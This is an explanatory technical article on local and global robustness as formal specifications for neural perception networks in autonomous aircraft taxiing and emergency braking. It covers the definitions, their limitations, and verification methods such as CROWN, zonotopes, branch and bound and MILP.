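# Local and global robustness as formal specifications for image-based perception in autonomous systems

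## Perception networks, images and specifications

A neural network is locally robust at a given image if no small change to that image alters its output by much, and globally robust if the same holds around every image. Researchers in formal verification, who prove statements about programs mathematically, use both properties as specifications for perception networks in autonomous cars and aircraft. A perception network turns a camera image into an estimate of the vehicle's situation, such as its distance from the centre line of a taxiway or from an obstacle ahead. These estimates affect the vehicle's safety only through a feedback loop in which each estimate changes what the camera records next.

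### The closed loop

Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, divide such a vehicle into a sensor, a perception network, a controller and the dynamics, meaning the physics of how the vehicle moves. At any moment the vehicle has a state s, which holds the quantities that matter for safety, such as position, heading and speed. Everything else that shapes the picture belongs to the environment conditions e: the time of day, clouds, rain, tyre marks on the tarmac. State and conditions together determine the image x = c(s, e), where c is the camera map. The perception network p returns an estimate p(x). The controller k converts the estimate into an action, such as a steering angle, and the dynamics f take the old state and the action to a new state. One turn of the cycle is therefore

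s(t+1) = f( s(t), k( p( c( s(t), e(t) ) ) ) ).

The new state then produces a new image, which closes the loop. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) uses the same equation with different symbols.

Engineers can usually write down k and f in a line or two, and at least in principle they can write down p, since a trained network is a long but explicit formula. But the camera map would have to include the lens optics, the ground texture and the sun's position, and it has no closed form, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. One state also corresponds to many images, because e varies while s stays the same. This variation can affect how well the network performs, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with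 Neural Perception* (2025) reports dramatic differences between bright and dark light for the taxiing network described next.

### Two running examples

Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line while it taxis. A neural network estimates the cross-track error and the heading error from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. The cross-track error is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, in metres, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line. According to Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, the network has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360×200 pixels. They report a mean absolute error of about 1.2 metres in the position and 7.9 degrees in the heading.

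Much of the research uses a much smaller related network, TinyTaxiNet, which Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) built for *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. They wanted a network that a proof tool could analyse quickly, and achieved this mainly by shrinking the input image. They crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose, convert the rest to a grey image of 128×256 pixels, and divide it into an 8×16 grid of square boxes. Each box becomes one pixel, whose value is the average of the 16 brightest pixels in the box. They then shift the mean brightness to 0.5 to reduce the effect of changes in light. The network has only 32 ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

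Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, turned this into the benchmark that most later work repeats. A simulated Cessna moves at a constant 5 metres per second along a runway whose edges lie 10 metres either side of the centre line. Write y for the cross-track error, θ for the heading error and φ for the steering angle. With 5 metres between the front and back wheels, and a time step of 0.05 seconds, the dynamics are

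y ← y + 0.25 sin θ,  θ ← θ + 0.05 tan φ,

and the controller steers by a fixed rule applied to the network's estimates ŷ and θ̂:

φ = −0.74 ŷ − 0.44 θ̂.

The camera delivers one image per second, and the controller holds φ constant between images. Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres off the line and parallel to it, and the network estimates both position and heading perfectly. The rule then gives φ = −3.7 degrees. The benchmark's ranges are in metres and degrees, and the rule makes sense only in those units, since 3.7 radians would be more than half a turn. Over the next second, the nose swings about 3.7 degrees towards the line and the aircraft drifts about 15 centimetres inwards. From the next image, the rule gives roughly −2 degrees, and so on until the aircraft settles. If the network had estimated 3 metres instead of 5 from the first image, the command would have been −2.2 degrees. The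 controller could not have detected the error, because nothing else in this benchmark measures the position.

The other example is automatic emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle, and its state consists of the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. In Cai and colleagues' version, distances run up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, and the controller issues a new braking command 20 times a second. A perception network estimates d from a camera frame, while the car itself supplies v without error. In Akinwande and colleagues' description, the frames are only 32×32 pixels, in grey or colour, and the car slows by 2.53 m/s² with no braking command and by 7.93 m/s² under full braking. From 20 metres per second, it therefore needs about 25 metres to stop with the brakes fully on, and about 79 metres if the controller never applies them. At that speed, a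 car 60 metres from the obstacle has plenty of room to stop if the distance estimates lead the controller to brake in time.

### Images as vectors

A verifier treats an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 360×200 pixels has three values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, so its list has 360 × 200 × 3 = 216,000 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The image space X is the set of all such lists. It contains every picture the wing camera could take, and far more lists that look like television static and that no camera would produce. For TinyTaxiNet, each list has 128 numbers.

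Robustness concerns small changes, so it needs a way to measure how far apart two images are. Two common measures are the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single entry, and the L2 or Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L2 distance extends ordinary straight-line distance to many dimensions. For example, the three-pixel grey images x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and x′ = (0.3, 0.5, 0.7) differ by 0.1, 0 and 0.2 in their entries, so the L∞ distance is 0.2 and the L2 distance is √(0.01 + 0 + 0.04) ≈ 0.22. If all three pixels had changed by 0.2, the L∞ distance would still be 0.2, but the L2 distance would rise to about 0.35.

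The gap between the measures grows with the size of the image. Katz and colleagues note that turning a single greyscale pixel from white to black gives an L2 distance of 1. In a 128-pixel image, so does changing every pixel by about 0.09. On a full TaxiNet image, a change of 0.01 in every entry, which a person would hardly notice, has an L∞ distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of about 4.6. A distance bound therefore means little without knowing the measure and the number of entries in the image. Julian and colleagues use L∞, so every pixel may change, but none by more than the bound.

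### What a specification is

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, define a formal specification as a precise, mathematical statement of what a system is supposed to do. For a network on its own, this usually takes the form of a condition on inputs, a condition on outputs and the words "for all":

for all x in A, p(x) is in B.

A single input in A whose output falls outside B refutes the specification. A proof has to cover every input in A, and testing cannot provide one because A normally contains infinitely many images. The tools that Katz and colleagues describe use the opposite convention, in which B contains the forbidden outputs, and they require A and B to be convex polytopes (regions with flat sides).

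A specification can be precise without being useful. For example, one could require TinyTaxiNet to estimate a cross-track error between −10 and 10 metres for every 8×16 image whose pixels all lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A tool could prove or refute this specification, but neither result would help a pilot much, because nobody knows which positions on the runway, if any, produce those images.

That specification is a component-level property because it concerns only the network, whereas a system-level property concerns the whole loop over time. Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, wrote this requirement in temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time, as "always, cross-track error ≤ 1.5". For runs that started up to 8 metres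 off the line, they weakened it to require that the aircraft come within 1.5 metres within 10 seconds and then stay there until the simulation ended. Păsăreanu and colleagues used two limits that Boeing indicated, a cross-track error of at most 8 metres and a heading error of at most 35 degrees. The benchmark of Katz and colleagues counts only a departure from the runway, at 10 metres, as a failure. A controller may satisfy one of these properties and violate another.

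The "for all" in a system-level property covers every starting state and every sequence of environment conditions. Cai and colleagues express this using the reachable set, which contains every state that the loop can enter from the given starting states under any such sequence. The system is safe if the reachable set contains no unsafe states. For the braking car, the unsafe states are those with d ≤ 0.

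None of these properties refers to pixels or to the network. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, makes this point about emergency braking, where the requirement is that the distance between car and obstacle always exceed some minimum. He recommends starting from such properties because people know how to write them. His example also shows that the network's accuracy and the car's safety can be only loosely connected. The network misclassified several road images, and some of those errors were harmless, while another was a real hazard.

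### Why correctness resists specification

The obvious component-level property to prove is that the network's output is correct. For some networks, engineers can come close to specifying this formally. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, takes inputs such as the position of an intruding aircraft. Because each input has a defined meaning, a condition like "the intruder is near" can be written as an inequality on one or two numbers, and researchers have proved a range of safety properties for a neural-network version of the system. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) contrast ACAS Xu with perception, arguing that it bypasses the specification problem because the information reaches the network already interpreted.

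A single pixel has no fixed meaning in terms of the objects in a scene. Girard-Satabin and colleagues consider the requirement that a car detect all pedestrians in any image that contains them, whatever the weather or the camera angle. To state it as "for all x in A", someone has to define A, the set of images that contain a pedestrian, as a condition on perhaps 216,000 pixel values, and no exact characterisation of what a pedestrian looks like exists. A formula for B, the set of correct outputs, would need to state where in x the pedestrians are, and anyone who could compute that from x without mistakes would not need the network. A specification for the taxiway would likewise have to define, in pixels, every image that looks like a runway with its centre line 5 metres to the left, including wet runways and runways at dusk.

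*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that more careful engineering will eventually fill this gap: developers use neural networks for these tasks because training does not require an explicit specification. If a usable definition of "pedestrian" in pixels existed, a conventional program could apply it directly.

There is a way to state correctness without describing a single pixel, which is to start from the state. Mitra and colleagues observe that although nobody can realistically specify lane markings by the colour of pixels, it is easy to require that the estimated distance to the centre of the lane be close to the true one. In the notation above, with r as the largest error allowed:

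for all s and e, the distance between p(c(s, e)) and s is at most r.

This condition is exact and is what a controller needs, but it includes the camera map c. A tool that can reason about p cannot check the condition without a formula for c, and no such formula exists for a real camera. Researchers have tried replacing c with a model, but the proof then applies to the model's images rather than the real camera's.

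Robustness gets round the obstacle by dropping the comparison with the truth. Instead of asking whether p(x) matches the state, it asks whether p(x) and p(x′) match each other whenever x and x′ are close:

if the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, then the distance between p(x) and p(x′) is at most δ.

Local robustness fixes x as one chosen image and lets x′ vary, while global robustness lets both vary. Both properties are defined using only the image space and the network, so they don't require defining a centre line or modelling a camera. Katz and colleagues write that the verification community has concentrated on such properties partly because plausible images are difficult to describe. The choice is understandable, since it made a question about perception precise enough for a proof tool to answer.

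The robustness condition refers to neither the camera nor the true state. A braking network that overestimates the distance to every obstacle by 10 metres can satisfy it as well as an accurate network can, because adding 10 metres to both of the estimates being compared doesn't change the difference between them. Omitting the camera and the true state makes robustness possible to specify, but the argument about its value for safety also centres on that omission.

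## What local robustness demands around one image

Local robustness is defined for one image x, usually from a test set, and a perturbation set, which contains the altered versions of x that the network must tolerate. In most research this set is the ball of radius ε around x, which contains every image x′ in the image space X whose distance from x, ‖x′ − x‖, is at most ε. The required behavior on this set depends on the kind of output the network gives.

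### Labels, numbers and boxes

A classifier gives each image a label, such as "vehicle" or "person". It is locally robust at x if every image in the ball gets the same label as x:

for all x′ in X, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then p(x′) = p(x).

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out this definition, which was already common, for their proof tool Reluplex in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted a requirement that makes sense for any network, so that engineers would not have to write a new one for each system. Their paper uses δ for the radius and ε for the output tolerance, the reverse of the usage here. Guy Katz, the first author, is not the Katz of the taxiing benchmark.

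A regression network's numerical outputs nearly always change slightly when the image changes, so local robustness requires only that |p(x′) − p(x)| ≤ δ for every image x′ in the ball around x.

Katz and colleagues proposed a version of this for classifiers, in which the network's confidence in each label has to stay close to its value at x. The result can depend heavily on the tolerance. They tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs, with the radius fixed at 0.018. It was robust at three inputs with a tolerance of 0.01, at four with 0.02 and at all five with 0.03. For a vehicle, the controller's design can help in choosing δ. The steering rule in the taxiing benchmark multiplies the estimated cross-track error by 0.74, so a δ of 0.5 metres lets an image perturbation move the steering command by up to 0.37 degrees through that estimate.

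An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness for a detector that finds the runway during a landing approach. It measures how well two boxes match by intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if boxes of area 6 and 9 share an area of 1, their IoU is 1/14. The detector is robust at an image x if, for every image in the perturbation set, its most confident box has an IoU of at least t with the true box around the runway, where t is set to 0.5.

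This definition compares the output with the true box, so it also requires the network to be correct. It assumes that no perturbation in the set moves the true box, as Cohen and colleagues state explicitly. The threshold is also stricter for small objects. If a box of 40×20 pixels shifts sideways by 4 pixels, its IoU with the original is 0.82, but for a box of 8×4 pixels the same shift gives 0.33. This may partly explain why their trial network was unstable when the aircraft was far from the runway.

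Robustness is harder to specify for street-scene detectors because, as *LipSSD* (2026) explains, they produce a varying number of boxes and then discard the low-confidence and overlapping ones. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) focus on one failure, in which a small perturbation makes a valid object disappear from the output, and their guarantee is probabilistic.

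Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, put many such definitions into one form. An adversary starts from x and looks for an image x* that belongs to a set of admissible images, lies within distance α of x, and changes the network's behaviour by at least β. The network is robust at x if no such image exists. For the classifier above, every image in X is admissible, α is the radius ε, and the adversary's goal is to change the label. For the regression network, the goal is to change the output by more than δ. The admissible set can also be limited to certain images, such as rotated or darkened copies of x.

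The adversary can also look for the closest image that changes the label. The network is robust at every radius smaller than the distance to that image, and Katz and colleagues point out that a proof tool can approximate this distance by binary search. The attacker need not be real, because a proof that the adversary must fail also covers sensor noise of the same size.

### Four properties under one name

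"Robustness" doesn't refer to the same property in every paper. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four properties that underlie different training methods. Let y be the true label of x.

| Property | Condition on every x′ in the ball |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the true label y has the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | the probability of y is at least η |
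| Standard robustness | ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖ |

Classification robustness is slightly stronger than the definition with p(x′) = p(x). It holds exactly when the network satisfies that definition and classifies x correctly.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, since every image in the ball is within ε of x. The converse is false because standard robustness lets the output change by the full δ however close the image is to x. Suppose an estimate rises by 0.5 metres within a distance of 0.001 of x and then stays level. Standard robustness holds with δ = 0.5, but Lipschitz robustness requires an L of at least 500.

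Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5, because the probabilities add up to 1 and no other label can have a higher probability than the true one. The implication fails with η = 0.4, because the true label could have a probability of 0.42 and a wrong one 0.45.

Standard robustness does not imply either of the two classification properties, nor does either of them imply it. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. If a perturbation lowers this to 49% and the network now classifies the digit as a 9, classification robustness fails even though the output barely changes. If the probability instead rises to 91%, classification robustness holds, but standard robustness fails for any reasonable δ.

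They also used a proof tool to check 200 test images on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The network trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied standard robustness at 100% of the images but classification robustness at only 34%. Standard robustness allowed the scores, which ran from −100 to 100, to change by up to δ = 10, and this left room for the top label to change. None of the networks satisfied Lipschitz robustness at any image, partly because the parameters made that condition stricter. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, it allowed a change of at most 1, a tenth of what the standard condition allowed. A percentage of "robust" images is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the property, the norm and all the constants.

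### What a proof leaves open

A draft ISO/IEC standard defines robustness more broadly, as the degree to which an AI system can maintain its level of performance under any circumstances, according to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024). Someone who applies that definition to a local robustness proof will think the proof guarantees far more than it does.

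The network can be wrong about x. If it labels a photograph of a person as "no object", a proof that p(x′) = p(x) throughout the ball means that it gives every image in the ball the same wrong label. Researchers can check for this by testing the centre image first. For instance, *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) calculates its success rate only over images that give an acceptable error when unaltered.

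A network can also be perfectly robust when its output doesn't depend on the image. Setting every weight in TinyTaxiNet's last layer to zero leaves only that layer's fixed offsets, so the output might be 0 metres and 0 degrees for every picture. The network then satisfies standard robustness at every image, for every ε, with δ = 0, and Lipschitz robustness with L = 0, which no useful network can do. Classification robustness and the box condition of Cohen and colleagues would expose a constant network because they refer to the correct answer, but only at images for which somebody has supplied it.

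Finally, a proof at 10,000 test images covers only the 10,000 balls around them. In TinyTaxiNet's image space, with 128 pixels, an L∞ ball with ε = 8/255 fills at most about one part in 10^154 of the volume. That figure exaggerates the gap, since nearly all of the remaining volume consists of images of random noise. But the proof applies to the next camera frame only if that frame lands in one of the balls, and the definition gives no reason to expect that it will. Katz and colleagues suggest drawing the test inputs at random from a distribution that represents real use. This gives statistical evidence about other images, but not a proof.

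### An obstacle that fades into the road

Local robustness assumes that the correct class stays the same throughout the ball, but low contrast can make this false. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) describes Airbus's testing of classifiers on 224×224 grey images from taxiing aircraft, with the classes aircraft, vehicle, person and "negative" (no object). Suppose such an image shows a vehicle at grey level 128 on tarmac at level 120, and ε = 8/255. In an 8-bit image, one grey level is 1/255 on the scale from 0 to 1, so darkening every vehicle pixel by ε makes the vehicle indistinguishable from the tarmac. The correct class for the resulting image is "negative", but the property still requires "vehicle".

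Darkening every pixel of the vehicle by 8 levels produces an image x° that shows only empty tarmac, at a distance of exactly ε from x. A network that classifies x correctly and is robust there must also answer "vehicle" for x°. Local robustness therefore requires a false alarm in this case, and proving that the property holds proves that the network will raise it. The reverse case is worse, because a network that classifies x° correctly and is robust there must answer "no object" for x, where a vehicle blocks the way.

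A test set could contain both x and x°, and no network can be right and robust at both if the contrast is 16 levels (2ε) or less. The picture halfway between them, in which the vehicle is half as visible, then lies within ε of both. To be right and robust at both images, a network would have to answer both "vehicle" and "no object" on this picture, which is impossible however much data the engineers collect. Casadio and colleagues warn more generally that classification robustness can become logically inconsistent for images near a boundary between classes, and they advise against using it.

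Real vehicles are less uniform. A single black tyre 60 levels darker than the tarmac puts x and x° 60 levels apart in L∞, which removes the contradiction, although a perturbation in the ball can still fade out everything except the tyre. Low contrast does matter on real roads. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite a fatal crash of a partly self-driving car whose manufacturer admitted that the camera had failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky.

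The choice of norm determines which obstacles a permitted perturbation can erase. Suppose an obstacle covers n grey pixels, each differing from the background by c. Erasing it takes a distance of c in L∞, c√n in L2, and n in L0, which counts the altered pixels. A perturbation within an L∞ ball can therefore erase a faint obstacle of any size, while one within an L0 ball can erase a small obstacle of any contrast. *FocusBranch* (2026), which verifies robustness in L0, describes the guarantee as an unchanged prediction under any perturbation of up to ε pixels, and a distant pedestrian may cover fewer than ε pixels.

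The L2 distance has the same problem with small or faint objects. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch in which an L2 change of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple. A random change of the same size is imperceptible, but any L2 ball large enough to include it also includes the image with the pineapple.

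### The same conflict in metres

A regression network has no class boundary to cross, and δ gives it some slack, but a similar limit applies. Let the camera take image x in state s and image x′ in state s′, where s is a single number such as the distance to an obstacle. Suppose that the two images lie within ε of each other and that the network is locally robust at x. To get from s to s′, one can go through the two estimates, and the triangle inequality gives

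|s − s′| ≤ |s − p(x)| + |p(x) − p(x′)| + |p(x′) − s′|.

The middle term is at most δ, and the outer terms are the network's errors on the two images. The errors therefore add up to at least |s − s′| − δ, and the larger of them is at least half of that:

larger error ≥ (|s − s′| − δ) / 2.

Suppose the braking car's frames at 50 and 58 metres from an obstacle differ by less than ε, and δ is 1 metre. The estimate is then wrong by at least 3.5 metres at one of the two distances. This could be either distance, and an overestimate would delay the braking. If the frames are up to 2ε apart and the network is robust at both, the same argument through the halfway image gives a lower bound of (|s − s′| − 2δ) / 2 on the larger error.

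Part of this limit applies to any network, robust or not. If two states s and s′ produce the same image, the network gives the same estimate for both, so at least one of the errors is at least |s − s′| / 2. Robustness extends this confusion from identical images to all images within ε, including pairs that a more sensitive network could have told apart.

The bound also applies to a classifier's confidence. If the correct value is 1 for the vehicle image and 0 for the empty image, then with δ = 0.1 the confidence is off by at least 0.45 on one of them. Standard robustness thus avoids the outright contradiction, but the network gives intermediate confidence for faint obstacles, which may be justified.

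Engineers can also use the inequality to test the specification. If the controller tolerates an estimation error of r, then any two states whose images are within ε of each other must differ by at most 2r + δ. Otherwise, no network can be both accurate and robust enough, however it is trained. But finding such pairs of states requires the camera map c, which the robustness specification was meant to avoid.

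### Networks that ignore too much

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this conflict in existing networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. For 87% of the test images, a mathematical proof guarantees that one of these networks assigns the test image's correct digit to every image within an L∞ distance of 0.4.

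They altered digits within that distance, aiming to make a person read a different digit, first with an algorithm on 100 images and then by hand on 50. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones. The certified network's labels matched the people's on 63% of the automatic alterations and 12% of the handmade ones.

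These percentages are the exact complements of 37 and 88, as one would expect from a network that almost always sticks to the original digit. On the automatic alterations, it did so 96% of the time. The proof was sound, as Tramèr and colleagues say, but the network met a specification that required the wrong answer.

Undefended networks made fewer of these mistakes. When automatic alterations of size 0.3 changed how people labeled an image, an undefended network agreed with the people in 33% of cases, and a network trained to resist perturbations of that size agreed in none. These two figures come from only a few dozen images, so the exact gap is uncertain. But in a series of networks trained for different values of ε, agreement with people fell as ε grew.

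Such networks do well on ordinary tests because MNIST contains only centred and cleaned-up digits, and hardly any of them lie close to a digit of another class. A network can therefore rely on crude features that happen to work on the dataset. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and small perturbations barely affect it, but it is of little use for recognising handwriting in general.

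Tramèr and colleagues constructed a simple mathematical task with the same structure. One feature, which is either −1/2 or 1/2, determines the true label. Another, which is either −1 or 1, agrees with the label almost always in the cleaned data but hardly ever helps outside it. A classifier that uses only the second feature is almost perfectly accurate on the cleaned data and remains so under perturbations of up to 0.99, but a perturbation of just over 0.5 can reverse the true label. On such data, a high robustness score is evidence that the classifier has learned the wrong feature.

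### Smaller balls and their price

An ε of 0.4 is too large for road images, but much smaller changes can also alter what a natural image appears to show. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an L∞ change of 16/255 makes a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fool people on small photographs. The natural remedy is to choose ε below the smallest change that alters the true label of x, which they write as ε*(x). Every image in the ball then has the same true label as x, so a network is right to give them all the same label. For the network to be robust at the nearest image of the other class as well, ε must be below half of ε*(x). Katz and colleagues had already listed the need for a different radius at each image as a drawback of local robustness.

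Very small balls are harmless, but a proof over one covers very little. With ε = 0.0004, Cohen and colleagues could prove their box condition for 97.2% of the runway images, and the share fell to 75.0% at 0.0006 and 27.8% at 0.0008. Even 0.0008 is only a fifth of one grey level, too little to hide anything that an 8-bit camera can record. If a network reads 8-bit pixels directly, an L∞ ball with a radius below 1/255 contains no recordable image other than x itself. Resizing or averaging the image produces values in between, so the ball can contain other inputs for networks that receive images processed this way.

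For larger balls, someone has to find ε*(x). An altered picture with a new label shows that ε*(x) is no larger than that alteration, but failing to find one within a given distance doesn't show that ε*(x) is larger than that distance. For example, on the digits, at the same distance of 0.4, the algorithm changed people's answers on 37% of its images, while a person with an image editor changed them on 88%. Proving that the whole ball keeps its label would require defining the true label for every image in it, and nobody can write that specification of correctness.

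A better distance measure doesn't help either. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the truth if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance and a single labelled example per class, you could classify every new image correctly by finding the nearest example. Constructing the distance is therefore as hard as the recognition task.

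Image-specific radii also make the requirement weakest for the hardest scenes. A vehicle that differs from the tarmac by 2 levels gets an ε of less than 2/255, while a white aircraft at noon may get a much larger one. If the engineers use a single ε for the whole test set, the faintest obstacle in it determines the value for every image. Even a cautious ε may not prevent networks from becoming too insensitive. Tramèr and colleagues found that training for an ε below 0.1 already made networks perform worse than undefended ones on the altered digits. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits improved agreement with people, but for large ε, agreement was still lower than for an undefended network.

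Another option is to specify how the output should change. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, verifies that the detection network's output responds monotonically to the intensity of the target's signal. A constant network would still pass a monotonicity test that allows the output to stay level, so for one part of the system the study also requires the output to exceed the detection threshold across a specified range of blur. The engineers can write such properties because they can describe how the signal and the blur alter the input, which is much harder when the target is a pedestrian.

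## How local robustness is checked

To check local robustness at an image x, a verifier searches the ball around x for an image that violates the property. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that image. If the verifier can show that the ball contains no such image, it has proved the property.

For a classifier, verifiers usually work with the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, state that the network is robust at x if the smallest margin in the ball is above zero.

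*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) defines a verifier as a function with three possible results: proved, refuted with a counterexample, or inconclusive. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a complete one always proves or refutes the property given enough time. In practice, complete verifiers run with a time limit, so they also leave some cases undecided.

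Many tools begin with an attack, because a single counterexample is enough to disprove local robustness and can often be found quickly. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from an image in the ball and uses the network's gradient to find the small change that reduces the margin fastest. It makes that change and repeats, moving any pixel that leaves the ball back to the edge. A failed attack does not prove robustness, so the tool then has to bound the output over the whole ball.

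### A two-input network checked by hand

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, illustrate their method on a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

This example is small enough to verify by hand. The inputs x1 and x2 are the pixels of a two-pixel image, f is an estimate in metres, ε = 0.1 in the L∞ distance, and δ = 0.25.

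At the image (0.6, 0.3), the estimate is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, so the property requires f to stay between 0.95 and 1.45. In the ball, x1 runs from 0.5 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.4. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and the difference x1 − x2 between 0.1 and 0.5. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. Adding them gives [0.8, 1.6], which is too wide to prove the property. It doesn't refute the property either, because f could reach 1.6 only if x2 were 0.4 in the first unit and 0.2 in the second.

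Linear bound propagation avoids this error by carrying formulas, rather than ranges, through the network. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers everywhere in the ball, so f = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. The second pixel cancels out, leaving the exact range [1.0, 1.4], which proves the property.

The image (0.5, 0.5) is harder to check. The estimate there is 1.0, so f must stay between 0.75 and 1.25 as each pixel varies from 0.4 to 0.6. The first ReLU's input lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The second ReLU's input is b = x1 − x2, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so it outputs b for some images in the ball and zero for others. Interval arithmetic bounds the second ReLU's output between 0 and 0.2, and f between 0.8 and 1.4.

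No single straight line matches a ReLU on both sides of zero. CROWN, a widely used form of linear bound propagation, encloses it between two lines. The upper line joins the ends of the graph, which gives ReLU(b) ≤ 0.5b + 0.1. The lower line can be αb for any slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting the upper line gives

f ≤ (x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.1 ≤ 1.3.

The lower line gives f ≥ 0.8 whatever the slope. The range [0.8, 1.3] is better than the intervals' but still exceeds 1.25.

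Zonotopes express the same dependencies in another way. Each pixel becomes a centre value plus a noise term, x1 = 0.5 + 0.1·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.1·e2, where e1 and e2 can each take any value from −1 to 1. Sums and differences keep these terms, so anything that cancels in the network also cancels in the calculation. An undecided ReLU adds a new term for the error of replacing it with a line. Here the second ReLU becomes 0.5b + 0.05 + 0.05·e3, and the output is

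f = 1.05 + 0.15·e1 + 0.05·e2 + 0.05·e3,

which again lies between 0.8 and 1.3.

A verifier can close the gap by splitting the problem on the sign of b. If b ≥ 0, then f = 2·x1, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If b ≤ 0, then f = x1 + x2, which has the same range. These cases cover every image in the ball, so f always lies in [0.8, 1.2] and the property holds. With δ = 0.15, the property would be false, and an attack could find the counterexample (0.6, 0.5), where f is 1.2.

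### Branch and bound, and exact encodings

Branch and bound repeats this splitting automatically. The verifier bounds the output, and if the bounds are too loose, it picks an undecided ReLU, creates one subproblem for each sign, and bounds both. It stops when it has proved every subproblem or found a counterexample. A verifier can instead cut the ball into smaller boxes, but De Palma and colleagues split ReLUs because this works better when the input has many dimensions, as images do.

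The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bounds. It adjusts the slopes α to make the bounds as tight as possible and includes the sign conditions from earlier splits when bounding each subproblem. It runs these calculations in large batches on a graphics processor.

The problem can also go to a general-purpose solver. In a mixed-integer linear program, each undecided ReLU gets a variable d that is either 0 or 1. For the second ReLU in the example, with output z, the constraints are

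z ≥ 0,  z ≥ b,  z ≤ 0.2d,  z ≤ b + 0.2(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces z = b, and d = 0 forces z = 0, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. A solver that maximises x1 + x2 + z under them finds the true maximum, 1.2. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, summing the last two constraints gives z ≤ 0.5b + 0.1, which is CROWN's upper line.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. Reluplex, built by Guy Katz and colleagues, first solves the linear part of the problem while allowing some ReLU outputs to be wrong. It then repairs them one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only when repeated repairs fail. When the newer NeuralSAT finds that a combination of ReLU input signs is impossible, it records the conflict so that it can skip similar combinations later.

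All these methods can take exponentially long. With k undecided ReLUs there are up to 2^k combinations of signs, or about a trillion when k = 40. In the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that a given input is a violation, but no known method always finds one, or rules one out, in less than exponential time.

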